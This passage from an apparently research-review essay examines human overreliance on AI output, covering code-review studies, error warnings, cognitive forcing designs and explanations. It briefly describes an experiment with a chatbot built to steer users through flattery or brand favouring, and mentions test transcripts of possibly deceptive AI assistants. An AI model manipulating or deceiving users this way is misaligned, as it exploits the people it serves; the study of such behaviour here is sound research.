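Khojah and colleagues also left out tests, which may have changed how people reviewed the code. They describe an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues (2020), in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if the tests are good, but with weak tests the reviewer may miss faults that only a careful reading of the code would reveal.

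### Explanations and difficulty ratings

Some review tools recommend whether to accept or reject a change, and an explanation might help reviewers see when that recommendation is wrong. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to decide on nine real pull requests with recommendations from GPT-4o. Each person used three versions of the tool, with three pull requests per version. One version gave only the recommendation, another added a list of reasons, and the third also highlighted the relevant code and explained how that code had led to each comment.

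Average trust rose with the amount of explanation, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 on a five-point scale. But participants made the same decision as the AI in 67% of cases when they saw only the recommendation, 89% when they also saw reasons, and 77% when they saw the full explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation makes a tool seem more credible but also gives the reviewer more to disagree with.

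However, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had decided. If that decision counts as the right answer, every disagreement with the AI was a mistake, so the experiment can measure underreliance but not overreliance. Fuller explanations may have made participants more critical, but in these cases criticism led them away from the right answer. One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's reasons seemed plausible but appeared to contradict its conclusion. If some recommendations had been wrong, being more critical might have prevented errors.

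The study also does not show conclusively that trust keeps rising with detail while agreement peaks in the middle, and Gao and colleagues present this idea as a hypothesis for later work. After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was reliably higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was reliably higher with reasons than with none. But the differences between the two versions with explanations could be chance. A programming error also paired some pull requests with some versions more often than others, so part of the effect may come from the pull requests themselves.

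A rating given without reasons can also affect how reviewers judge code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) asked 206 students and 50 professionals to rate how hard a short piece of Java code was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Before they saw the code, some participants read that a fictional expert system had rated it 3, some read that the system had rated it 8, and some read no rating.

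People's judgements shifted towards the rating they had read. Among students who saw the harder of two pieces of code, the average judgement was 4.67 after a rating of 3, 5.25 after no rating, and 6.22 after a rating of 8. The actual difficulty of the code had a much larger effect than the supposed rating. The results for the easier code fit this pattern less well, because students who had read no rating found it harder (4.0) than either of the other groups did (2.56 and 3.25). Wyrich and colleagues found no sign that professionals resisted the effect better than students, but some groups contained few professionals, and one had only two.

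This looks like anchoring, although participants may also have deferred to the rating because it came from an expert system. The researchers didn't test whether the rating affected how well people understood the code. In an earlier experiment with 43 students, members of the same research group found that a similar rating changed how understandable the code seemed but not how well the students understood it. In a real review, the danger might therefore be that reviewers plan too little time. A reviewer who reads that a change is a "minor cleanup" may set aside five minutes for something that needs thirty. Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide how much time to set aside.

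### When the reviewer wrote the prompt

The participants in these experiments reviewed code they had not asked for. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) instead watched developers use LLMs on their own projects. Seven students and seven professionals each worked for an hour with an LLM of their choice and said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as running the program, writing a prompt or pasting in a suggestion, and judged which showed a bias.

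They labelled 983 actions, or 48.8%, as biased. Of the 808 actions that involved an LLM, they labelled 456, or 56.4%, as biased. For the other 1,205 actions, the share works out at 43.7%. The abstract gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved an LLM, but by the counts in the body of the paper, that share is 456 of 983, or 46.4%.

These figures depend on a very broad definition of bias. Zhou and colleagues grouped 90 biases into 15 categories, one of which covers treating an LLM like a person, for example by thanking it. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, settled disagreements by discussion, and could see whether an LLM was involved. Developers also chose when to use an LLM, so if they used it mostly for difficult or tedious work, the work itself may have made bias more likely.

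The figures also don't show that LLMs made development much more biased overall. Zhou and colleagues labelled 47.1% of all actions as biased when they applied an older set of categories. Chattopadhyay and colleagues labelled 45.7% with the same categories in a 2020 study of developers working without LLMs.

To estimate the harm, the researchers counted how often developers later had to undo, redo or discard an action. This happened to 29.5% of LLM-related actions, compared with about 22% of the others. Among the LLM-related actions, developers reversed 29.8% of those the researchers had labelled as biased and about 29% of the rest, so the label hardly predicted whether developers would reverse an action. Reversals are an incomplete measure of harm, though, because they miss faults that nobody noticed within the hour.

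The researchers' descriptions of what developers did are more useful than the overall percentage. The most common category, with 156 LLM-related actions across 13 of the 14 sessions, was "instant gratification", where a developer takes a quick result despite likely problems later. The category that includes automation bias came second, with 102 actions by ten developers. In one case, a developer who wanted to avoid writing HTML asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard in Python and pasted in the code without reviewing it. When it failed, he switched to another AI tool and kept pasting in its suggestions until one ran without an error, which took seven minutes. He tested only whether the program ran, although many faulty programs also run without errors.

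Other developers wrongly rejected good suggestions. One received a faulty answer from ChatGPT while debugging and then dismissed a later, correct answer because it seemed to repeat the first. Another developer got an error from ChatGPT's code for reading a file and blamed the programming environment. She copied and ran the code again several times before noticing that the file path was wrong. Zhou and colleagues classified her behaviour as fixation, a category that includes anchoring. Developers later reversed 43% of the LLM-related actions in that category, the highest rate among the common categories.

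If the labels are roughly right, developers checking their own LLM output accept it more often to save time or effort than because they think the LLM knows better. That fits the effort explanation of automation bias. But the two motives are hard to tell apart in a recording, even when the developer is thinking aloud.

### How people review AI-written pull requests

Outside the laboratory, many AI-written changes receive no visible human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents for popular open-source projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation in the review.

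Duma and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Most changes of either kind had no visible human review, so in these projects the lack of review was not specific to AI-written code.

Among changes that received any review, people did the whole review for 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the AI-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

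When people took part, they left an average of 1.4 ordinary review comments on an AI-written change and 2.4 on a human-written one, calculated from the paper's counts. These averages overstate how much people said about the code itself, because they include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). People took part about equally often but commented less on the AI-written changes. They could have scrutinized those changes less, but the changes may also have been smaller or simpler, and Duma and colleagues did not control for size or complexity.

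The records also miss silent reviews, in which a project maintainer reads every line, finds nothing wrong and merges the change without a comment. Duma and colleagues count these as no review because the records don't distinguish them from changes merged unread. For the same reason, a company can't rely on comment counts to tell whether its staff check AI-written code. Its figures may also differ from those of open-source projects, since a company can require a colleague's approval before any change goes in.

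Requiring a reviewer's approval doesn't specify what the reviewer has to do. Khojah and colleagues found that their participants' employers often asked for extra care with LLM-written code but rarely explained what that meant. Participants also disagreed about whether the developer submitting the code or the reviewer is responsible for verifying it. If each assumes that the other has checked it, a fault can get through even if neither trusts the AI much.

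### Bias or lack of time?

A reviewer who approves a faulty change may have run out of time. Developers average more than six hours a week on code review, according to research by Bosu and Carver that Gao and colleagues cite. At 40 minutes per review, six hours is enough for nine pull requests. If LLMs help a team produce eighteen, its reviewers have to skip half of them, spend 20 minutes on each, or find another six hours. More faults would get through even if the reviewers trusted AI no more than they trusted their colleagues.

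Attention can also run out within a single review. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fregnan and colleagues changed the order in which 106 participants saw the files of a code change. Participants were more likely to find a bug in the files they inspected first. The experiment compared file positions, so a preference for AI output can't explain the result. A team that studied only the bugs it missed might still blame automation bias, especially if an LLM had written the code in the last file.

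Researchers could tell the two causes apart by varying review time and the apparent author separately. If reviewers mainly lack time, they should miss fewer faults when they have fewer changes to review, and the apparent author should make little difference. If they favour AI output, they should miss more faults in code they believe an AI wrote, even when the code is identical and they have plenty of time. A company could test this by planting known faults in a sample of changes, hiding the author for a random half, and varying how many reviews people do each day. It would need safeguards so that nobody merges the planted faults by accident.

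Sensitivity (d′) and the response threshold would not be enough to identify the cause. A reviewer who has no time to open the related files and one who has time but doesn't bother should both have a lower d′, but extra time would help only the first. It would therefore help to record which files reviewers open, how long they actively read them, and how many other reviews are waiting.

The time between submission and approval is a poor measure of reading time. If a change waits two days in a queue and the reviewer then reads it for four minutes, the measured time is about two days. Approval times could therefore rise while reviewers spend less time on each change.

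No existing study fully separates the causes, but some offer clues. Tufano's participants spent no less time when they had GPT-4's review, yet they found no more of the planted faults. A narrower search explains this more easily than a lack of time does. In the GitHub data, nearly equal levels of human participation suggest that something common to both kinds of change, such as workload or a project's habits, explains much of the missing review. The smaller number of comments on AI-written changes could still reflect bias.

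Teams may also skip reviews on purpose. A change that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment may not need a second reader, whoever wrote it. A team could check whether it is skipping the right reviews by counting how often the unreviewed changes later needed a repair, and by having someone properly review a random sample of them. If the sample contains few faults that matter, skipping those reviews probably saved time and did little harm.

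## Do warnings and instructions make reviewers more accurate?

The cheapest remedy for missed errors is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. An organisation can put a disclaimer under every output, state how often the system is wrong, describe a known kind of error, remind reviewers to verify, or run a short course. Once written, a warning costs little more to show to ten thousand reviewers than to ten.

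Reviewers see the same fixed message beside correct and incorrect outputs, so the message itself can't help them tell which is which. Unless it gets them to check more evidence, it may only make them more willing to reject any output, so a fair test must also count the correct outputs they reject.

### Warnings before a simulated diagnosis

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each screen showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, which participants classified as positive or negative by its majority colour. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI offered its own classification above the picture. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60–40 split in favour of one colour. The researchers then announced that the AI was disconnected, and participants classified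 25 more samples alone. Five of these had the split that the AI had got wrong.

In the first experiment, 175 university students read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that such systems can help reduce human error. Half of them also read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

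| What participants read | Mistakes on samples the AI got wrong | The same mistakes after the AI was gone | Mistakes on similar samples the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| **Experiment 3** | | | |
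| General warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% | 13% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that people should hear an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence is weak, because the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. The only reliable difference was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read no figure. It appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase, after the students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more. Earlier findings on the wording also conflict. Vicente and Matute cite Lacson and colleagues (2005), who found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid, and Kim and Song (2020, 2023), who found that either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

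The warning may have worked mainly by reminding students to look at the cells. It doesn't seem to have worked by correcting their beliefs about the AI, because the students who read no figure guessed its error rate most accurately afterwards (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but followed its errors most often. Skitka's students also followed an aid that they rated as less accurate than it was.

The published averages and spreads imply that the general warning reduced mistakes on the samples the AI got wrong by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 22) and by 3 points in the third (roughly −9 to 15). These ranges overlap considerably, so the two results don't clearly conflict. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result suggests a reduction of about 9 points. That is a useful gain from a two-sentence warning, but most of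 the problem remains. In the third experiment, participants who used the AI and saw the warning made eight times as many mistakes on the samples the AI got wrong as participants who worked without it.

### Repeating the AI's mistake after it has gone

Participants kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. A reviewer who has worked with a faulty tool may therefore repeat its errors when working without it. Warned participants repeated the mistake less in all three experiments, but the difference has good statistical support only in the second.

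Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment protected people. Their evidence is that unwarned participants still did reliably worse than those who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant. The results point in the same direction, so some protection is likely, but its size is uncertain.

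The last phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, warned participants were about as likely as unwarned ones to classify these in the direction of the AI's bias. So the warning may have made people less likely to repeat a clear mistake, but there is no good evidence that it stopped the AI from influencing their judgement of doubtful cases.

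### Did they also reject correct advice?

The last column of the table shows little sign that warned participants simply lowered their threshold for rejecting the AI's recommendations. In the second experiment, they rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 70% for unwarned participants, but both groups made mistakes on 6% of the similar samples where the AI was right. By a rough signal-detection calculation, a lower threshold alone would have raised the warned group's mistakes on those samples from 6% to about 13%. The warning therefore seems to have made people better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, at least in this experiment.

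It probably did so because checking was easy. The cells were on the same screen as the recommendation, and people working alone classified nearly every sample correctly, so participants who had doubts could resolve them with a glance at the cells. Someone reviewing an LLM's summary of a long file has to find the relevant page first, so doubt may only make them approve the summary more slowly or reject it without good reason.

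The participants were also students and online volunteers. Professional knowledge might make a warning more useful, since a physician has a better idea of what to check, but physicians don't always use the evidence they have. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians trusted an AI's wrong classifications of patients and did not use the available information to override them. In one of the two experiments, they also failed to notice that the treatment they were judging didn't work.

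### Doubting an answer is different from checking it

A warning must change several things to prevent an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, and distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with another source, and a person can try to do this and still fail. Reliance means letting the answer affect the decision.

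The claims handler with the €8,400 summary could fail at any of these points. They might read "AI can make mistakes", feel some doubt and approve the payment anyway because twenty other files are waiting. They might open the photographs instead of the builder's invoice and find nothing wrong. Or they might find the €4,800 invoice, assume the system had used a later one, and keep the higher figure. If an experiment records only the final approval, researchers can't tell which of these failures occurred, and each needs a different remedy.

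Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no notice. Spearing and colleagues made people more skeptical of AI in general, but this did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

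One reason warnings can fail is that making reviewers doubt a model doesn't give them more time to check its answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a model's answer when a task demands more thought than they can spare, even if they don't especially trust the model. A reminder to verify adds work without making the task easier.

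A specific warning at least shortens the search for errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read where an AI system tended to fail. This helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. An insurer could similarly tell its claims handlers that the system often takes amounts from old quotations, so they should compare every amount with the latest invoice.

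Specific warnings have their own risks. A handler who compares the amounts may feel that the review is finished and miss the plumber's note. A list of known errors could also narrow reviewers' attention, as the automated reviews seem to have done in Tufano's experiment. Warnings can also go out of date when a model update changes the typical errors.

The evidence that specific warnings work better is promising but indirect. Vicente and Matute didn't compare a general warning with a stated error rate in the same experiment, and knowing the error rate didn't show people which samples to distrust. A better test would give one group a general warning, another a description of the AI's usual error and a third no warning, then have all three review output containing both that error and unfamiliar ones. If the description helped only with the usual error, its value would depend on how much of the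 harm that error caused.

### A traffic light for physicians

The most relevant trial of a nudge for professionals combines a general message with information about each case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial of faulty ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, report it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

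Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders didn't know which group each physician was in.

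This result is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that warnings alone improve accuracy. The traffic light changed from case to case, so unlike a general disclaimer, it gave physicians new information about which recommendations to doubt. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show whether the figure had any effect. If the three LLMs shared ChatGPT's mistake, a reassuring signal could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

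The overall score also combines cases with faulty and correct recommendations. Physicians might have improved by 15 points on the faulty cases and stayed the same on the others, or improved by 20 points on the faulty cases and lost 5 on the others because they rejected good advice. Both patterns would give an average gain of about 7.5 points when half the recommendations are faulty. If only 10% were faulty, the first would give a gain of 1.5 points and the second a loss of 2.5, so a hospital would need to know which pattern to expect.

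### Does training help?

Training might prepare reviewers better than a sentence on a screen, but the available trials mostly don't isolate its effect. The physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had all taken a course on AI, and faulty advice still misled them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Because the trial had no group of untrained physicians, it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the faulty advice.

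Much shorter training has the same problem. Hayden and colleagues began their exercise for second-year medical students with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, we can't tell from the results how the students would have reviewed the chatbot's advice without the lecture.

Training may still help people get more from correct AI output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLM support brings larger benefits when physicians also receive AI-literacy training. But learning to ask a model better questions is a different skill from noticing a bad answer. To measure whether training helps people notice bad answers, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups the same mixture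 of right and wrong output.

### Telling writers about the AI's values

Information about an AI can also reduce reliance without mentioning errors. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words as they typed. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on its answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as religion and the importance of family.

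The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. Reliance was 36% without the chart and 24% for people who saw the chart before writing, a relative fall of about a third. Two other groups filled in the values survey before they saw the AI's values, and one saw the two sets of answers side by side. Their reliance fell less, and the fall was not statistically significant. Averaged over all three groups that saw the values, the relative fall was 20%. The researchers appear to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which makes the main result look more certain than it is.

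The side-by-side comparison gave people the most specific information but worked no better than the plain chart. Perhaps detail helps only when it is relevant to the output being reviewed. Gao and colleagues found that most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so people often relied less on suggestions that had little to do with what they had read.

That may be a good result for personal writing, because people who saw only the chart wrote texts that were less alike and more often included particular memories. But a description of a favourite food can't be wrong, so the experiment measured reliance but not whether it was appropriate. A reviewer of financial figures who reacted the same way would question many correct figures because of a warning about something else.

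### The case for a warning, and what repetition does to it

The main argument for warnings is that they require little time or money. Even a 9-point reduction in accepted errors is useful if the warning takes only a few seconds and causes few needless rejections, as seems to have happened in the tissue task. Warnings probably compare well with the small accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment, which cost money and had no effect. They also don't require access to the model, so an organisation can add them to a system it bought from someone else.

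Because warnings are easy to add, it is tempting to use them in place of a proper check. Blanchard and colleagues discuss the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also cite courts that sanctioned lawyers for filing citations invented by AI. In their reading, responsibility depends on how people verified the output, and disclosing that it might be wrong offers limited protection.

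Warnings can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024), in which people trusted a fair model less after an explicit warning about bias. They recommend matching the warning to the system's actual performance. That is difficult for a general-purpose LLM, which may be excellent at copying figures from a table but poor at applying the accounting rule behind them.

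None of these studies followed reviewers long enough to show whether they get used to a warning. The benefit in the second tissue experiment showed no clear sign of fading, but the session lasted only about 14 minutes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer that appeared with every piece of advice and reminded people to verify it. The paper acknowledges that the effect of such a fixed disclaimer might not last. A person who reviews 100 outputs a day would see the same reminder about 22,000 times in a working year.

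Showing a warning only when there is a particular reason for doubt can slow this habituation. But reviewers may then assume that an output without a warning is safe, and check it less carefully than if there were no warnings at all. The radiology readers missed cancers that the AI hadn't marked, which suggests that this danger is real. An organisation that tries selective warnings should therefore also count the errors that reviewers miss in outputs without one.

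## Does it help to change what reviewers see and when?

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes reviewers think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by withholding it until they have given their own. Reviewers can't skim past this step as they could a warning. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use diagnostic time-outs or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Other designs keep the timing the same but add reasons, a second answer or a set of smaller questions to the screen.

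### Three ways to hold back the AI's answer

With "answer first", the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, then keeps or changes it. This should weaken anchoring because the first value the reviewer considers is their own. It also exposes any disagreement with the AI, which may make the reviewer curious about the reason. However, the reviewer does the whole task before getting any help, so the AI saves little time. People can also anchor on their own first answer, as Romeo and Conti noted in their review.

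A forced wait shows reviewers the case immediately but the AI's answer only after a fixed delay. This weakens anchoring if they use the time to form a view, but they may check their messages instead. For someone who reviews 100 outputs a day, a 30-second wait on each adds 50 minutes.

With advice on request, the AI's answer stays hidden until the reviewer clicks a button. A reviewer who settles the case without clicking cannot anchor on it. Letting people choose may also avoid the resistance they sometimes feel when unrequested advice contradicts their first idea. Clicking takes almost no effort, but a reviewer who always clicks immediately gets no protection from anchoring.

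All three forms require something to judge before the AI's output appears. A radiologist can grade a scan unaided, but someone reviewing an LLM's summary has nothing to review until the summary exists. The nearest equivalent is to work from the source first. For example, a claims handler could write down the total on the latest invoice and anything the policy might exclude before opening the summary, though this takes much longer than giving a grade.

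### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three forms in an experiment with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with one with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, some of which were wrong. It explained each suggestion by estimating the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

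In one condition, people worked without AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Of the remaining three conditions, one had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only on request.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing everything immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better without the AI. The designs that reduced overreliance most also received the worst ratings. People found them harder to use, liked them less and trusted them less.

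Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more if they had a higher "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how motivated someone is to do effortful thinking. Forcing may therefore give the least help to the reviewers who most need a push to think.

Every forcing design in the experiment also included explanations, so the comparison doesn't show what forcing does when the AI gives only an answer. Overreliance may also have fallen because participants rejected suggestions more readily, not because they judged them better.

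### Later tests of forcing

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies.

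The type of task may explain the difference. Looking longer at a photograph of a meal can help a reviewer notice the rice, but a reviewer who thinks longer about whether a patient will become violent may find nothing that settles the question and use the extra time to justify the AI's answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence that people catch more errors when the facts are easy to check.

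Recording an answer first may also give less protection than it seems to. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the participant switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, the participant switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

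Participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer for bad advice as a wrong answer for good advice. Their accuracy still rose from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right 77.5% of the time. No group saw the AI's suggestion before answering, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped a little or not at all.

Participants then answered a third time with one of six kinds of extra support. Showing them the AI's confidence beside their own significantly improved accuracy, but having the AI ask questions that prompted reflection did not, nor did asking participants to enter their own confidence. Each group had only 18 people, so the two null results are weak evidence. An earlier study by Danry and colleagues (2023), which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe, found that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than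 when it gave an explanation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in a longer conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. Without any protection, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Each group had 30 people, so the written reply might have helped slightly or done some harm, but the results give no evidence that it was worth adding.

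Having people answer first may suit open-ended work better if the AI then comments on their reasoning instead of presenting a rival answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people build an investment portfolio with two kinds of AI assistant. One recommended investments, and the other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then added feedback to their text. The second led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort, while the first gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. Because a portfolio has no single right answer, the study can't show how either assistant affects whether people accept errors.

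### When explanations make checking cheaper

Showing reviewers an AI's reasons for an answer, so that they can notice bad ones, has not worked well on average. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's answer improved it no further. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. This would fit the rise in trust in the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues.

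Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed a more precise account, in which reviewers weigh effort against benefit. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer, use the explanation to check it, or work out the answer alone. Accepting takes the least work. Checking becomes attractive only if it takes clearly less work than solving the task and the reviewer has something to gain from being right. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

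Suppose the claims handler would need 20 minutes to work out the repair cost from the sixty-page file. An explanation that "the amount reflects the builder's assessment of the damage" sounds sensible, but the handler would still need about 20 minutes to find that assessment and check the amount, so they will probably accept the €8,400. If the summary instead links the amount to the total on the builder's invoice, the handler can see in ten seconds that the total is €4,800.

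The same kind of link can't help a reviewer notice that the summary omits the plumber's note, because there is no sentence about the note to attach a link to. Making checking easier should therefore reduce commission errors more than omission errors.

Research on links to sources supports this account. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct answers and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. But an LLM can invent a source, so the reviewer has to open the link.

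The account may also explain a mixed result for partial explanations. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried to make people think by showing them only part of the AI's solution. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This result would be expected if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check, rather than by making people fill in the gaps.

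Some explanations can make reviewers less likely to notice large errors. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which this could happen when people saw how a model reached its prediction, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

The AI can instead show reviewers the relevant evidence without a verdict. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which an AI showed pilots the constraints at nearby airports as they worked through a decision. The pilots accepted this support more readily than a recommended airport, and it led to less overreliance. Combining it with recommendations made decisions faster.

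### Splitting the AI's advice on used cars

Mishra and colleagues tested whether more detailed advice helps people tell good advice from bad. Their 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars but did not work in the trade. Each saw photographs, specifications and asking prices for 16 cars and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time.

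Half of the participants saw only this overall verdict. The others also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based on the photographs alone and one based on the specifications alone. Half of each group received written explanations of the verdicts they saw. In the table, the first two rows compare participants with and without the separate verdicts, and the last two regroup the same participants by whether they received explanations. The values for sensitivity (d′) and response threshold (c) are calculated from the published percentages.

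| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The separate verdicts made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, and the threshold for objecting rose. Explanations also increased agreement with correct advice, but they didn't clearly change how often people rejected wrong advice. The small rise in sensitivity with explanations could easily be due to chance.

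Accuracy nevertheless rose with the amount of detail, from 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% for those who saw everything. When an AI is usually right, people become more accurate simply by agreeing with it more. On these figures, the separate verdicts would increase accuracy as long as fewer than about 45% of the AI's verdicts were wrong. But participants who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups.

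The effect came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. For these cars, seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People took the agreement as confirmation. They did not use disagreement as a warning, and showing them verdicts that disagreed changed almost nothing.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore useless as evidence in this experiment, but participants had no way to know that and received no feedback from which they could have learned it. In a real system, agreement might be informative, although two verdicts from one model can share the same mistake.

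### Two answers or several smaller questions

An AI can also show its uncertainty by giving two possible answers, or leave part of the work to the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. The questions covered facts, long texts, science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. The participants were paid online workers who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects.

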